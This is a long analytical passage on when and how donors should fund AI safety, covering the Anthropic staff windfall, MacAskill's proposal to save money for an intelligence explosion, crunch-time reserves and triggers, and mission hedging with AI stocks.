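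That useful bonus depends on finding a group that large funders will later want and that they wouldn't have started themselves. The advocate thinks small donors have an advantage here. Good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from the existing large funders. Those funders also tend to avoid work that might embarrass them, such as building public movements or organising religious communities and trade unions. Many small donors with different opinions will also try a wider range of ideas than two or three institutions.

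Another forum writer had suggested saving money to donate later, but changed their mind after reading Ransohoff's essay because many of the best opportunities would soon have other funding. Some people who run charities were less convinced. One commenter said that a new organisation can't prepare for large sums until it has some money in the bank. Another had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global health and wellbeing charities. None had mentioned new interest from Anthropic's staff, and several were looking for income from sources other than donors.

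### Political work and independent money

Some political opportunities will pass before the lock-ups end. The advocate wrote before the November 2026 midterms, and it is now too late to give to those candidates. The new Congress meets in January 2027, four months before most of Anthropic's staff can sell most of their shares. Groups that want to influence its first AI bills have to hire people this winter. Campaigns for 2028 will also need early donors. Because of the $7,000 limit, a thousand people on ordinary salaries can together give a campaign far more than one billionaire can give it directly.

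The windfall will also help less with lobbying than its size suggests. Tax-deductible gifts can pay for only limited lobbying, and Anthropic says none of the stock in the Public Benefit Fund will go to lobbying or political giving. Separately, the company gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. That is four times what Eth and Perez thought all safety advocates spent on US policy in a year.

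But money from AI companies is a poor way to fund scrutiny of them. METR, for example, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation because it evaluates OpenAI's models. The forum essay *ea as a moloch nobody chose* describes how effective altruism led people to work at AI companies, which made them rich, and how their donations now support the organisations that evaluate and oversee those companies. Even Coefficient Giving is connected to an AI company through Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.

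A donor with no ties to the industry can give watchdog groups independent money, which the windfall can't provide. This is a good reason to choose such groups, but a weak reason to hurry. If a group refuses all money connected with AI companies, the windfall won't lower the value of the next independent dollar. The third number in the one-year rule then stays near 1, and waiting a year does 1.20 × 0.85 × 1.00 = 1.02 times as much good as giving now. The group's own situation, such as whether it could hire someone this month, would settle when to give.

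### If the money is late or small

The donations could instead be smaller than expected, and the field would then need the savings of people who waited. Large donors may keep their shares, give to other causes or lose most of their wealth before they can sell. Organisations that had hired staff expecting their gifts would have to lay people off, and anyone with savings to give could keep a good team together for relatively little money.

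A small windfall would not justify waiting, because giving now still came out slightly ahead in the lowest row of the forecast for 2027. Waiting is better only if the field's funding falls or barely grows. On the middle guess, a dollar given in 2027 does 0.60 times as much good as one given today. To justify waiting, a donor whose savings are outside AI companies would have to think there is about a 27% chance that funding halves instead, or about a 9% chance that it falls by 80%. The forum guess of a 10% chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value covered two years, so it implies roughly 5% for one. That is below the 9% threshold, but close enough that a more pessimistic donor could reasonably hold some money back.

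Two things would soften a fall in 2027. Coefficient Giving has already committed money for that year to many of the largest groups. Much of the expected funding also doesn't depend on the listing, since the $1.8 billion for 2026 was already coming before anyone at Anthropic could sell shares on the stock market. A donor who worries about a crash in 2028 or later has a better case for keeping a reserve, but money will also be less likely to matter by then.

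### Promises made in advance

Future donors can also bring forward some of the benefits of their donations. An employee who expects to give $200,000 in June can tell a group now, so that it can start recruiting. The employee could also borrow against their shares, or agree on a swap, in which another donor gives to AI safety today and the employee later gives the same amount to that donor's favourite cause.

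If enough of the future donors did this, small donors would have less of a gap to fill. The largest promise, the founders' $112 billion, is revocable and names no recipient or date, so a charity can't rely on it to offer somebody a permanent job. Until the founders choose where to give, a written promise from one employee to one group is more useful to that group than the founders' pledge.

A small donor can make such promises more useful by covering the months before the money arrives. Suppose a group has the employee's written promise but won't hire a researcher until the $200,000 is in its account. A $50,000 gift in December could pay the researcher until June, letting the work start half a year earlier. If the promise falls through, the gift will still have paid for six months of research, but the group may have to let the researcher go. Large funders could encourage such early gifts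 by repaying the first backers of any project they later expand, as the LessWrong advocate suggested. The small donor could then use the $50,000 to start something else.

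## The 2026 proposal to save most money for an intelligence explosion

In July 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, argued that large donors who take transformative AI seriously should invest most of their money now and spend it during the intelligence explosion, rather than hurry to give it away before the windfall. He was discussing early research on the question with Tom Davidson, a colleague at Forethought, which studies how society should handle very fast AI progress.

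According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund charitable projects, thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. For a donor with $1 billion, that is $300 million to $500 million instead of $50 million. MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year, well below the 5% that US private foundations must pay out annually, so a foundation could follow the plan only by moving money into something like a donor-advised fund.

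### Why MacAskill would wait

Forethought says a philanthropist who invests with transformative AI in mind could plausibly earn returns of 10 to 100 times. This assumes that markets underprice AI. Over four years, such returns would mean growth of 78% to 216% a year. If there were only a 50% chance of being able to use the money, a tenfold return would break even with donating now if each later dollar did a fifth as much good as a dollar today. With a hundredfold return, a fiftieth as much good would be enough.

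MacAskill also denies that donors must spend everything before AGI arrives. Most arguments for giving quickly under short timelines assume that money stops mattering around then. He expects people to face important choices during the intelligence explosion, and thinks money can still affect those choices. If a donor puts the yearly chance that money stops mattering at 5% instead of the 15% implied by Metaculus, the chance that it still matters after four years rises from 52% to 81%.

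AI workers are central to the proposal because they could remove the limit that hiring places on growth. A charity that receives ten times its usual budget today can't find ten times as many good people. Cook's model uses an exponent of 0.3 for returns to spending within a year, so ten times the spending buys only about twice as much research. If funders could run more copies of a capable AI researcher instead, the exponent might be closer to 0.8, and ten times the spending would buy 6.3 times as much research. The 0.8 figure is only illustrative, but most of the disagreement between MacAskill and his critics can be expressed as a disagreement about the exponent.

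Cheap AI thinking would also change relative prices. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. For example, if AI cut the cost of designing a vaccine from $50 million to $500,000 while health ministries were still working from budgets set the year before, a donor who noticed could fund a hundred designs for the former price of one. MacAskill and Davidson also think the patent system would stop making sense. A patent gives an inventor about 20 years of monopoly because inventing is expensive, which is hard to justify if AI can invent cheaply.

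Donors could also choose which fields advance first. MacAskill and Davidson call this differential intellectual development, and their examples include defences against engineered diseases, information security and research into how AI models work internally. They also include neglected "armchair" fields, which suit AI workers well because they need no laboratories. Two examples are population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The money could also help keep superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice from being limited to a small elite.

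MacAskill now favours saving because the decisive moment may be close, but he has favoured it before for a different reason. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), he described himself as unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy, partly because he didn't think a decisive moment was much more likely in the next decade than in 2072–82. Even then, he wanted donors to give far more than they were giving.

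### His doubts, and why small donors differ

MacAskill worries that the whole argument fails if learning to give well takes time that AI cannot shorten. This applies Ord's idea of serial depth to funders. A funder who wants to know whether a new kind of grant works may have to watch the recipients for a year, change the approach and watch again. Five rounds take five years, however many AI workers analyse the results. A donor who has given away 5% of the budget by the end of 2029 would start spending the other 95% with little practice.

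He and Davidson raise several other problems. New donors' money may crowd out the saver's. Spending too much too fast may attract grifters or distort the field. A richer world may offer worse opportunities for philanthropy. The donor may also stop wanting to give, so the two discuss committing the money in advance by irrevocably giving it to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. But the donor couldn't then correct the foundation if its constitution proved wrong for unforeseen circumstances. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an episode from October, MacAskill and Mia Taylor go further and suggest that wealthy donors consider handing off much of their giving to others. That would also help with speed, since a busy founder is unlikely to choose good grants in the few months when they matter most.

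The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, as MacAskill himself says, probably in large part because their gifts are small. A donor who adds $10 billion in one year to a field that spends $1.8 billion will quickly use up the best opportunities. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the field's spending, the average dollar of that gift does only 34% as much good as the first. Waiting for AI workers that can put large sums to good use might avoid much of this loss, but someone giving $10,000 doesn't face it in the first place.

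### One billion dollars out of two, or ten out of a thousand

Manifund's main objection is that philanthropic funding will grow faster than AI investments. It assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. For example, a donor could give $1 billion this year, which would be half the total, but instead waits for the money to grow tenfold. Meanwhile, the $100 billion a year that future donors are waiting to give, all of it in AI stocks, also grows tenfold. The donor then gives $10 billion out of $1 trillion, or 1%, so waiting has divided their impact by 50.

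The example compares funding for AI safety with giving to all causes. If $1 billion is half of this year's funding, the total is $2 billion, roughly what AI safety receives. The $100 billion is the top of Ransohoff's range for what AI wealth might add each year to giving for every cause. Reaching it would also require donors to give away, each year, a quarter of the roughly $400 billion in assets that Berger described in Asterisk. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) gives a lower figure of $40 billion a year, which depends on two stock market listings. Using $40 billion would raise the donor's final share only from 1% to 2.5%. Counting only money for AI safety would change that share much more.

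Other funders expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, so a donor who added $1 billion would provide 36% of the total. The middle guess for new money by 2028 was $2.5 billion a year. If all of this money grew tenfold before the donor gave, the others would give $43 billion and the donor $10 billion, or 19% of the total. Waiting would roughly halve the donor's impact rather than divide it by 50. The tenfold return doesn't change the donor's share, because everyone earns it. The share falls only because new donors have arrived, much as it would for each of Eth and Perez's shareholders if they all gave at once.

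Manifund's rule about shares is also extreme because, taken literally, it implies that the world would be no better off if every donor gave twice as much. MacAskill's claim about AI workers implies that later donors will be able to use very large sums well, which is nearly the opposite. The table compares a small donor's dollar given now with the same dollar invested until it grows to $10, while the field's yearly funding rises from $1.8 billion to $43 billion. The last column accounts for a 52% chance that money still matters after four years.

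| How quickly returns diminish | Good done by waiting, if money still matters | Good done by waiting, with a 52% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar's value falls in proportion to funding | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Cook's guess for research (exponent 0.3) | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| AI workers absorb large sums easily (exponent 0.8) | 5.3 | 2.8 |

So even a tenfold return justifies waiting only if AI workers make money much easier to use than it is now. They may not, because AI workers need chips, and if hundreds of donors and companies try to rent chips in the same month, the price will rise. The table also assumes the tenfold return. One of Manifund's readers objected to treating such returns as known, arguing that if they were that easy to earn, everyone in MacAskill's position should start a trading firm. Manifund answered that AI investments could easily beat the wider market, but that philanthropic giving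 would grow even faster.

### What a saver gives up before 2030

MacAskill does not want donors to stop giving entirely. He divides the options into ordinary donations, investing, and spending now on things that will let the donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the third option will often look best. Manifund replies that the third option is hard to tell apart from ordinary donations, since any early grant helps a new group grow and gives the funder practice. Manifund also doubts that anyone can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving enormous ones, and mentions MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions of dollars, as the usual example of someone who tried.

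If the two sides agree that preparation is valuable, much of their disagreement is about how much of it donors can fund. MacAskill estimates that the good opportunities available now could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. AI safety funders' expected giving rose by about $1.3 billion between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that his estimate is too low, though some of the new grants cover several years and some may turn out badly.

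Manifund's best example of spending that cannot wait is politics. It expected candidates and their supporters to spend $20 billion on the 2026 US election, and probably much more in 2028. That total is a poor guide to how much a safety donor could use well. But if the intelligence explosion comes in 2029 or 2030, the president who takes office in January 2029 will be in charge of the American response, and a donor who saves until after the November 2028 election will have missed the chance to influence who wins. Manifund also suggested giving $100 million to its own programme, in which selected individuals choose grants, so it has an interest in persuading donors to spend.

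Manifund's last objection is to giving AI control of the money. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. To Manifund, giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. The plan is also circular for someone whose main concern is AI safety. A donor would need good evidence that the AI was aligned before trusting it with the money, and by the time that evidence exists, researchers will have solved much of the problem the money was for.

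MacAskill's earlier work supports part of this criticism. Forethought's *Our research* summarises a March 2025 paper in which he and Fin Moorhouse argued that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems, and should prepare for some of them now. He could reply that the 5% is meant to pay for that preparation. Whether 5% is enough again depends on how many useful projects are ready for funding.

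### Survival or a better future

Mowshowitz objected more strongly, in a passage that a commenter quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible to make it go well. Money that arrives later would be "vastly less impactful" because humanity might already be dead or have lost control, or it might be winning, in which case funding would be abundant and the moments of greatest influence would be over. He added that buying AI stocks may speed up the danger, but accepted that donors can hedge across different futures. The commenter thought that MacAskill had hardly talked about risk in the podcast.

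Carol N (2026), who had posted *Contra MacAskill* on the forum, replied that the two men disagree about what donors should try to achieve. MacAskill thinks that some futures in which humanity survives are vastly better than others, so aiming for the best of them may do more good than preventing extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argued that improving the quality of the future matters as much as survival.

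Whether it is better to raise humanity's chance of survival or the quality of surviving futures depends on how high each already is. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and an average surviving future achieves 10% of what the best one would. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 of the best possible future. Raising the average quality from 10% to 11% adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, eight times as much. If the chance of survival is only 50% but surviving futures achieve 90% of the best, the same two changes add 0.009 and 0.005, so raising the chance of survival adds more.

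The answer affects when to give. Researchers have to make AI systems safe before those systems can take over, but many decisions that determine how good the future will be, such as who may claim resources in space and how people treat digital minds, will come up during or after the explosion. Donors who care most about those decisions therefore have a reason to save, while those who mainly want to prevent an AI takeover have much less reason, even if MacAskill is right about everything else.

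Mowshowitz's argument also leaves out a period in which the outcome is still open, AI can do a great deal of safety research, and money is still scarce. Some donors want to keep a smaller reserve for that period. They could do so without expecting a tenfold return or saving 95% of their budget.

### What a crunch-time reserve could buy

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy before moving to METR, describes this period in 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time* (2026). Crunch time is a possibly short window in which AI is powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically but is not yet beyond human control. Cotra thinks the main strategic question is whether people redirect that AI labour towards safety and defence or use it to make AI more capable. She says the leading companies are converging on a plan to have each generation of AI help align, understand and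 control the next. If they follow it, the amount of computing power they give to safety work during this period could matter a great deal.

In the interview, Cotra expected AI to outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. In March 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI again, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. The host who rebroadcast the interview in April thought crunch time had arguably begun.

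Computing power for automated safety research is the most obvious purchase for a reserve. Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt divides automated alignment work into running experiments, improving the theory and making particular AI systems more aligned. An outside funder can pay for experiments and theory, but only the company that owns a system can change it, so donors may be unable to fund a large part of the work. If an automated researcher costs $50 an hour to run, $10 million buys 200,000 hours, about what 100 people work in a year. If a rush for chips raises the price fivefold, the same money buys 40,000 hours. A donor could guard against this by paying for guaranteed computing power in advance. Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob also recommend securing computing power for important safety tools.

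The saved money could also fund emergency policy work, since legislators may want a draft law within days of a serious AI incident. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, has advised the American government to spend money now to keep its options open, including on "break-glass plans" for crises. A donor could pay for such plans in advance and keep a reserve to carry them out. After an incident, the reserve could pay for extra lawyers, public briefings and experts who can leave their normal jobs for three months. It would not create trust between those experts and the officials they need to persuade, which takes years to build.

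Some preparations take too long for any reserve to help. A crop trial, for example, needs a growing season however much money the donor has. The commenter who quoted Mowshowitz cited growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, and argued that the risk of nuclear war and pandemics rises sharply close to AGI.

### A trigger, liquid assets and ready recipients

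A donor who keeps a reserve needs to decide in advance what will make them spend it. "When AGI arrives" is a poor trigger because people mean different things by AGI. Cotra recalled a panel in New York at which about seven of ten speakers expected AI that could do everything humans can by 2030, yet eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra asked about the apparent contradiction, several retreated to a much weaker idea of AGI. A donor and a foundation's trustees could disagree in the same way about whether AGI had arrived, and the months when the money would be useful could pass before they settled it.

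Measurements make better triggers. Cotra proposes that companies publish their internal benchmark results, how much their own staff use AI, and any safety incidents, so that outsiders can notice an intelligence explosion early. She warns that badly designed rules could give companies the wrong incentives. Until companies have to publish this information, donors must rely on outside groups. METR's autumn 2026 report on Anthropic's faster progress would have met many triggers that a donor might reasonably have set a year earlier. A donor who did nothing after that report should write down what further evidence would make them act.

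The trigger could release money in stages. For example, a donor might grant a third after a credible report that the pace of AI progress has doubled, another third when a leading company says AI does most of its research without human direction, and the rest on a fixed date. Staged grants would let the donor learn which recipients use money quickly.

The assets in the reserve have to be easy to sell. Private shares, or shares under a lock-up, may be worth a lot but impossible to sell when the money is needed. Listed AI stocks are easier to sell, but they could fall sharply if the event that triggers spending is a serious accident or an emergency law that stops companies from training new models. A donor who expects to pay for policy work after such an event should keep that part of the reserve in cash and outside a donor-advised fund.

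Recipients need even more preparation. Suppose crunch time lasts six months and a donor needs three of them to find groups, check them and agree on terms. Half the time is gone before any work starts. If the donor instead spends 10% of the reserve now so that a few groups can arrange contracts, security and access to models, the remaining 90% can fund work almost at once. If results are proportional to the money spent and the time left, preparation raises what the reserve achieves from about 50% to 90% of what it could achieve if all of it funded work for the full six months. Both MacAskill and Manifund want this kind of early spending.

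### If the trigger comes late, or never

The most damaging failure is a trigger that comes too late. Companies may keep their strongest systems secret, so that outsiders learn about the explosion only after the important decisions. People may also dispute the evidence for months. A faster explosion would leave less time to spend the reserve, but several Forethought papers give some reason to expect the explosion to take months or longer. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that training an AI system from scratch takes months and that improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments, though they think companies may find ways around both limits. In a later paper, Davidson expects a shortage of data to slow the explosion but doubts that it would stop it.

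Suppose each dollar in a reserve would do five times as much good in crunch time as a dollar given today, after counting investment returns and other donors' spending. If the trigger comes late, the reserved money does no good. If AI develops gradually and crunch time never comes, the donor eventually gives the money away, and each dollar does 0.8 times as much good as one given today. With a 30% chance of acting in time, a 40% chance of being late and a 30% chance of no crunch time, the average is 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.74, so the reserve is better than giving now. With a 10% chance of acting in time and a 60% chance of being late, the average is 0.74, so giving now is better. If the chance of no crunch time stays at 30%, the two options are equally good when the chance of acting in time is about 15%.

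The assumed fivefold advantage could easily disappear, because a trigger that every funder can see will lead them all to spend at once. AI safety funders now give about $0.9 billion every six months. If large funders gave another $10 billion in the six months after the trigger, spending would be about 12 times as fast, and on the harshest assumption about diminishing returns, each dollar would do a twelfth as much good. Safety work would have to be 12 times as productive during crunch time to cancel this out. Christiano guessed that most work done close to catastrophe would be more than ten times as productive, but even that might not be enough. Cook and Corlouer's model of a fire alarm doesn't settle the question, because of the error Trammell found in it.

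A reserve can also go unspent if AI improves steadily, because each year may look slightly more urgent than the last without ever meeting the donor's conditions for spending it. Meanwhile, groups that needed the money close or never start. A fixed end date limits this loss. In the original one-year example, waiting a year multiplies the good done by 0.92. At that rate, a donor who gives everything away after three years because the conditions were never met has lost about 23% of the value of giving at the start.

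A donor who reacts to a false alarm makes an ordinary donation somewhat earlier than planned, while a donor who misses a real one may achieve nothing. It is therefore better to make the conditions for donating too loose than too strict, and to act on strong evidence without waiting for experts to agree.

A small donor has little reason to hold such a reserve, since large funders already have far more money than they could spend in six months. But there may be too few groups able to use that money. A gift of $10,000 today could help a policy group pay a lawyer to draft an emergency bill, or help a research group test whether its methods still work when AI systems run most of the experiments.

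## Holding AI stocks as a hedge against fast AI progress

Donors who hold money back to give later can practice mission hedging, which means investing in assets that gain the most in futures where a donated dollar does the most good. For AI safety donors, these are usually shares in AI companies and chipmakers. The shares should rise if AI advances quickly, just as safety work becomes urgent. If AI stalls, the donor loses money, but the field also needs it less.

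The economist Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed the strategy for charitable foundations. For example, when more people smoke, tobacco shares do well, and an anti-smoking campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people for the same money. A foundation that fights lung cancer could therefore own more tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would. Most foundations either sell such shares on principle or ignore what the companies do.

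### The covariance formula

expected good = (average wealth × average value of a dollar) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the donor tends to be richer in futures where a dollar does more good, and negative in the opposite case. In each possible future, the donor's wealth and the good a dollar does each differ from their averages by some amount. The covariance is the average, across all futures, of the product of these two differences.

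Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. A dollar in an index fund grows to $1.50 either way. A dollar in an AI stock grows to $2.50 if progress is fast and shrinks to $0.50 if it is slow, so the average is also $1.50.

| Good done by a dollar | Index fund | AI stock | Covariance for the AI stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 if fast, 1 if slow | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 if fast, 3 if slow | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

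In the top row, the AI stock does (2.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 2 = 4.0 units of good. In the bottom row, fast progress has made other donors so rich that they have already funded the best projects. The stock has the same risk and average return in both rows, but it does a third more good than the index fund in the top row and a third less in the bottom row. When the stock and the fund have equal average returns, as here, the stock is better only if a dollar does more good in the fast future than in the slow one.

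Someone who buys AI stocks because they think the market underestimates AI is making an ordinary bet on returns, which is a separate reason to own them.

*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (Hillebrandt 2018) extended Roth Tran's idea to individuals and to AI, and showed that a hedge can be worthwhile even if it earns less. In its example, a climate foundation has $1 million. Oil shares earn it $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while an ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the oil shares earn 30% less on average but buy an average of 3,050 years instead of 2,750.

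That result depends on an invented tenfold difference in how much good a given sum can do. Hedging hardly matters when the difference is smaller. One commenter tested an investment that grows by 0%, 5% or 10%, with the value of a donation rising by 0.4% for each 1% of growth. The covariance between growth and donation value then adds less than 0.1% to the good done.

Roth Tran later told the American Economic Association that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A donor who might switch from AI safety to global health has less use for it, because the hedge pays off when AI safety needs money.

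### Whether a dollar does more good if AI moves fast

In Roth Tran's model, money could be worth more when a problem is worse for two reasons. The damage may accelerate, as when developers destroy the last patch of a species' habitat. Or a programme, like the anti-smoking campaign, may remove a fixed fraction of the problem, so it achieves more when the problem is larger.

AI safety doesn't fit either description neatly. Michael Dickens, who built the decade-by-decade spending model, later studied mission hedging for AI and noted that the outcome may be nearly all or nothing. In that case, extra research matters only if the field would otherwise fall just short of what it needs. If fast progress makes failure nearly certain, money does more good if progress is slow, and the donor should own assets that gain value when AI progresses more slowly than expected. One forum commenter who was pessimistic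 about alignment recommended such a portfolio for this reason.

Cotton-Barratt gives the best argument that money does more good if AI progresses quickly, which is that fewer people will have worked on AI safety by the time AI arrives. The Oxford researchers' median estimate of this effect is a factor of 10. Jaan Tallinn, who invests in AI companies and donates to AI safety, also says his philanthropy is more needed if AI progresses faster.

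But other donors will also give more in those worlds. Manifund doubts that many people expect a singularity in 2029 and still keep all their money in cash. For the earlier example, the table shows how much more good a dollar must do in the fast future, with the field's funding held constant, for the AI stock to match the index fund. It assumes that other donors keep the rest of their money in the index fund and give everything away in either future.

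| Other donors' wealth in AI stock | Their funding, fast compared with slow | Break-even if value falls in proportion to funding | Break-even with Cook's guess for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times |
| Half | 2 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| All | 5 times | 5 times | 3.1 times |

If the factor of 10 is right, the AI stock is better in every row. If money does only twice as much good in the fast future, the stock is worse when other donors hold only AI stock, and breaks even or does better when they hold half their money in it.

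Funding can also rise without share prices rising, because funders like Coefficient Giving spend faster when they expect shorter timelines. Large funders' expected giving rose 3.7-fold in a year when AI companies' values rose sharply and METR reported faster progress. If the value of a donated dollar falls in proportion to the increase in funding, a dollar does more good now than a year ago only if faster progress and better projects have together raised its value more than 3.7-fold. That seems unlikely for a single year, so the recent evidence suggests a negative covariance between AI stock returns and the value of a donated dollar, at least for donors who fund the same groups as everyone else.

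Holding AI stocks may be a useful hedge for a donor who supports groups that AI shareholders avoid funding, such as campaigns to halt AI development. These groups' work becomes more urgent if AI speeds up, and shareholders who profit won't fund it. But a group that refuses money from AI companies may also be reluctant to take a donor's profits from AI shares.

When the covariance is negative, the same formula justifies holding less AI stock than an ordinary investor would. *When to diversify?* cites the FTX bankruptcy as a warning against concentrating a movement's wealth in one company.

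### How closely share prices follow AI progress

Even if money is worth more when AI progress is fast, AI stocks work as a hedge only if they rise in that case. Share prices already reflect the progress investors expect, so for the shares to rise, progress would have to be faster than expected and increase companies' sales and profits. Fierce competition could make AI both more dangerous and less profitable, and a frightening accident could lower share prices just as safety work becomes more urgent.

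Hillebrandt recommends investing in companies that cause the problem over those whose fortunes tend to move with it. Owning several is a better hedge than owning one, because a single company can fall behind while the industry advances. A company that protects itself against its own industry's decline, like an oil company that invests in solar power, is a weaker hedge.

In 2022, Dickens tried to measure how closely AI stocks follow AI progress. Across US industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. AI test scores had a correlation of 0.17 with a semiconductor index and 0.15 with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so chip shares were barely a better hedge than the whole market. The comparison covered 2008 to 2021, when AI was a small part of most technology companies' business.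 Anthropic's shares have since given donors a much more direct hedge, but they have traded for less than three weeks.

Dickens also calculated how much a group of like-minded donors should put into a hedge:

share of wealth = (correlation with AI progress × volatility of AI progress) ÷ (risk aversion × volatility of the hedge)

Volatility is the typical size of yearly ups and downs. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra wealth becomes less useful, like η in the Ramsey rule. The hedge is AI stock with the overall market's movement removed, for example by also betting against an index fund. With a correlation of 0.2, a risk aversion of 2, and yearly volatility of 12% for AI progress and 18% for the hedge, the share is 6.7%. A correlation of 0.5, Dickens's rough upper limit, raises the share to about 17%.

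The formula assumes that a dollar's value rises in proportion to AI progress, but whether it rises or falls is in dispute. It also treats all safety donors as one investor. Apart from Moskovitz's fortune, most of their wealth already seems to be in AI companies, far more than 17%. A small donor who accepts the formula therefore has no reason to add to the hedge.

Dickens was 70% confident that safety donors should not increase their mission hedging. Most could gain more by improving their ordinary investments, for example by diversifying and using some leverage. Dickens also saw a 20% chance of having missed something critically important and admitted that the assumptions about what money is worth in each future were largely made up.

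### Getting the money out in time

The donor has to sell the shares and make grants while the grants can still help. Hillebrandt thought mission hedging would work best if AI improved gradually, and quoted a warning that "You cannot short the apocalypse". A hedge against climate change has a similar limit, because oil profits could keep rising after money can no longer prevent the worst damage.

Suppose a dollar in the fast future does 3 units of good if the donor can use it in time and none otherwise, while a dollar in the slow future always does 1 unit. If the donor has a 50% chance of using the money in time, the AI stock does 2.1 units of good on average and the index fund does 1.9. If the chance is 20%, the stock does 1.0 and the index fund does 1.2. The stock is better only if the chance is above one in three.

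The donor could also give now instead of investing. If a dollar given today does 2 units of good, the stock is only slightly better than giving now when the chance of fast AI progress is 50%, and both investments are much worse when it is 20%. Hedging can make money do more good when a donor already has good reason to keep it, but it is seldom enough reason on its own to delay giving.

Tallinn says the difficulty of selling private shares is a big constraint on his philanthropy, and that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds "does not work too well" if timelines are very short. Publicly traded shares mostly avoid this problem.

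Options could protect against a sudden fall in AI shares, for example after a ban on training new models. Hillebrandt mentions the strangle, a pair of options that pays out if a price moves far in either direction. If the price doesn't move far enough, the buyer loses the cost of the options. A small donor who has to keep replacing them could easily spend more than the hedge is worth.

### Whether buying the shares speeds up AI

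The main moral objection is that AI investors help to fund the danger. Someone who buys a listed share usually pays another investor, not the company. But *Investing in light of AI risk* explains that a higher share price can still help the company raise money on better terms, buy other companies with its own stock, and pay staff in shares instead of cash.

The effect seems to be very small. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates what happens when socially conscious investors, who own slightly under 2% of the US stock market, avoid about a quarter of companies. The return those companies must offer investors, known as their cost of capital, rises by only 0.0044 percentage points. Other investors readily buy the shares because large portfolios of avoided and acceptable companies perform very similarly. Socially conscious investors would need to own more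 than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk says that even with a trade group's generous count of such investors, the increase would be only 0.08 percentage points.

If the effect is proportional to the money involved, buying $10,000 of AI shares saves AI companies about $22 a year in financing costs (0.0044% ÷ 2% × $10,000), or $110 over five years. In the favourable row of the first table, $10,000 in AI stock does 10,000 more units of good than it would in the index fund. The harm from the companies' savings would outweigh this gain only if each dollar saved did about 90 times as much harm as a dollar donated in the slow future does good. In the unfavourable row, the hedge does less good than the index fund, so any harm is a further reason not to buy.

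The estimate may understate the effect. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) points out that share prices also reward or punish managers for their decisions, even at a company that never raises new money, so an investor can influence managers by buying when they behave well and selling when they don't. AI shares are also less interchangeable with the rest of the market than the broad group of companies in Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, so each purchase may move their price more. But an older study that Roth Tran cites found that green investors would have to make up at least 20% of investment in a polluting company before their refusal to hold it led the company to adopt cleaner technology.

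Christiano (2019) is more favourable to selling harmful companies' shares, and argues in *Analyzing divestment* that the first dollar sold is extremely effective. An investor with a well-balanced portfolio loses almost nothing by holding slightly less of one company, so even a small benefit can justify the sale, though the cost rises as the investor sells more. This is a good argument for someone with no particular reason to own AI stocks, but a weaker one for someone who expects a large gain from hedging.

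ashl, in *ashl's Shortform*, challenged another common defence of buying big technology shares, that these companies have too much cash for their share price to matter. In 2026 they were on course to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centres, so their cost of capital clearly does matter. The estimate of 0.44 basis points isn't based on companies having spare cash, though, so the borrowing answers the defence without showing that a small investor has much influence.

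A METR employee replied with a deliberately pessimistic calculation, which assumed that half of a $5 billion investment in the chipmaker Nvidia would go directly into building AI infrastructure. The employee guessed that another $50 million for METR would reduce expected construction by the same $2.5 billion, by making a pause more likely if AI looked unacceptably dangerous. An extra 1% return on the investment would provide that $50 million, so donating it would offset the harm.

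ashl answered that these guesses did most of the work, and that companies could spend their extra money on lobbying. If each lobbying dollar led to $20 of construction, as ashl supposed, and the companies spent the whole $2.5 billion that way, the donor would need to give METR $1 billion to offset it. That is an extra return of 20% instead of 1%. But ordinary share purchases do not give companies half the money, so both calculations greatly overstate the harm.

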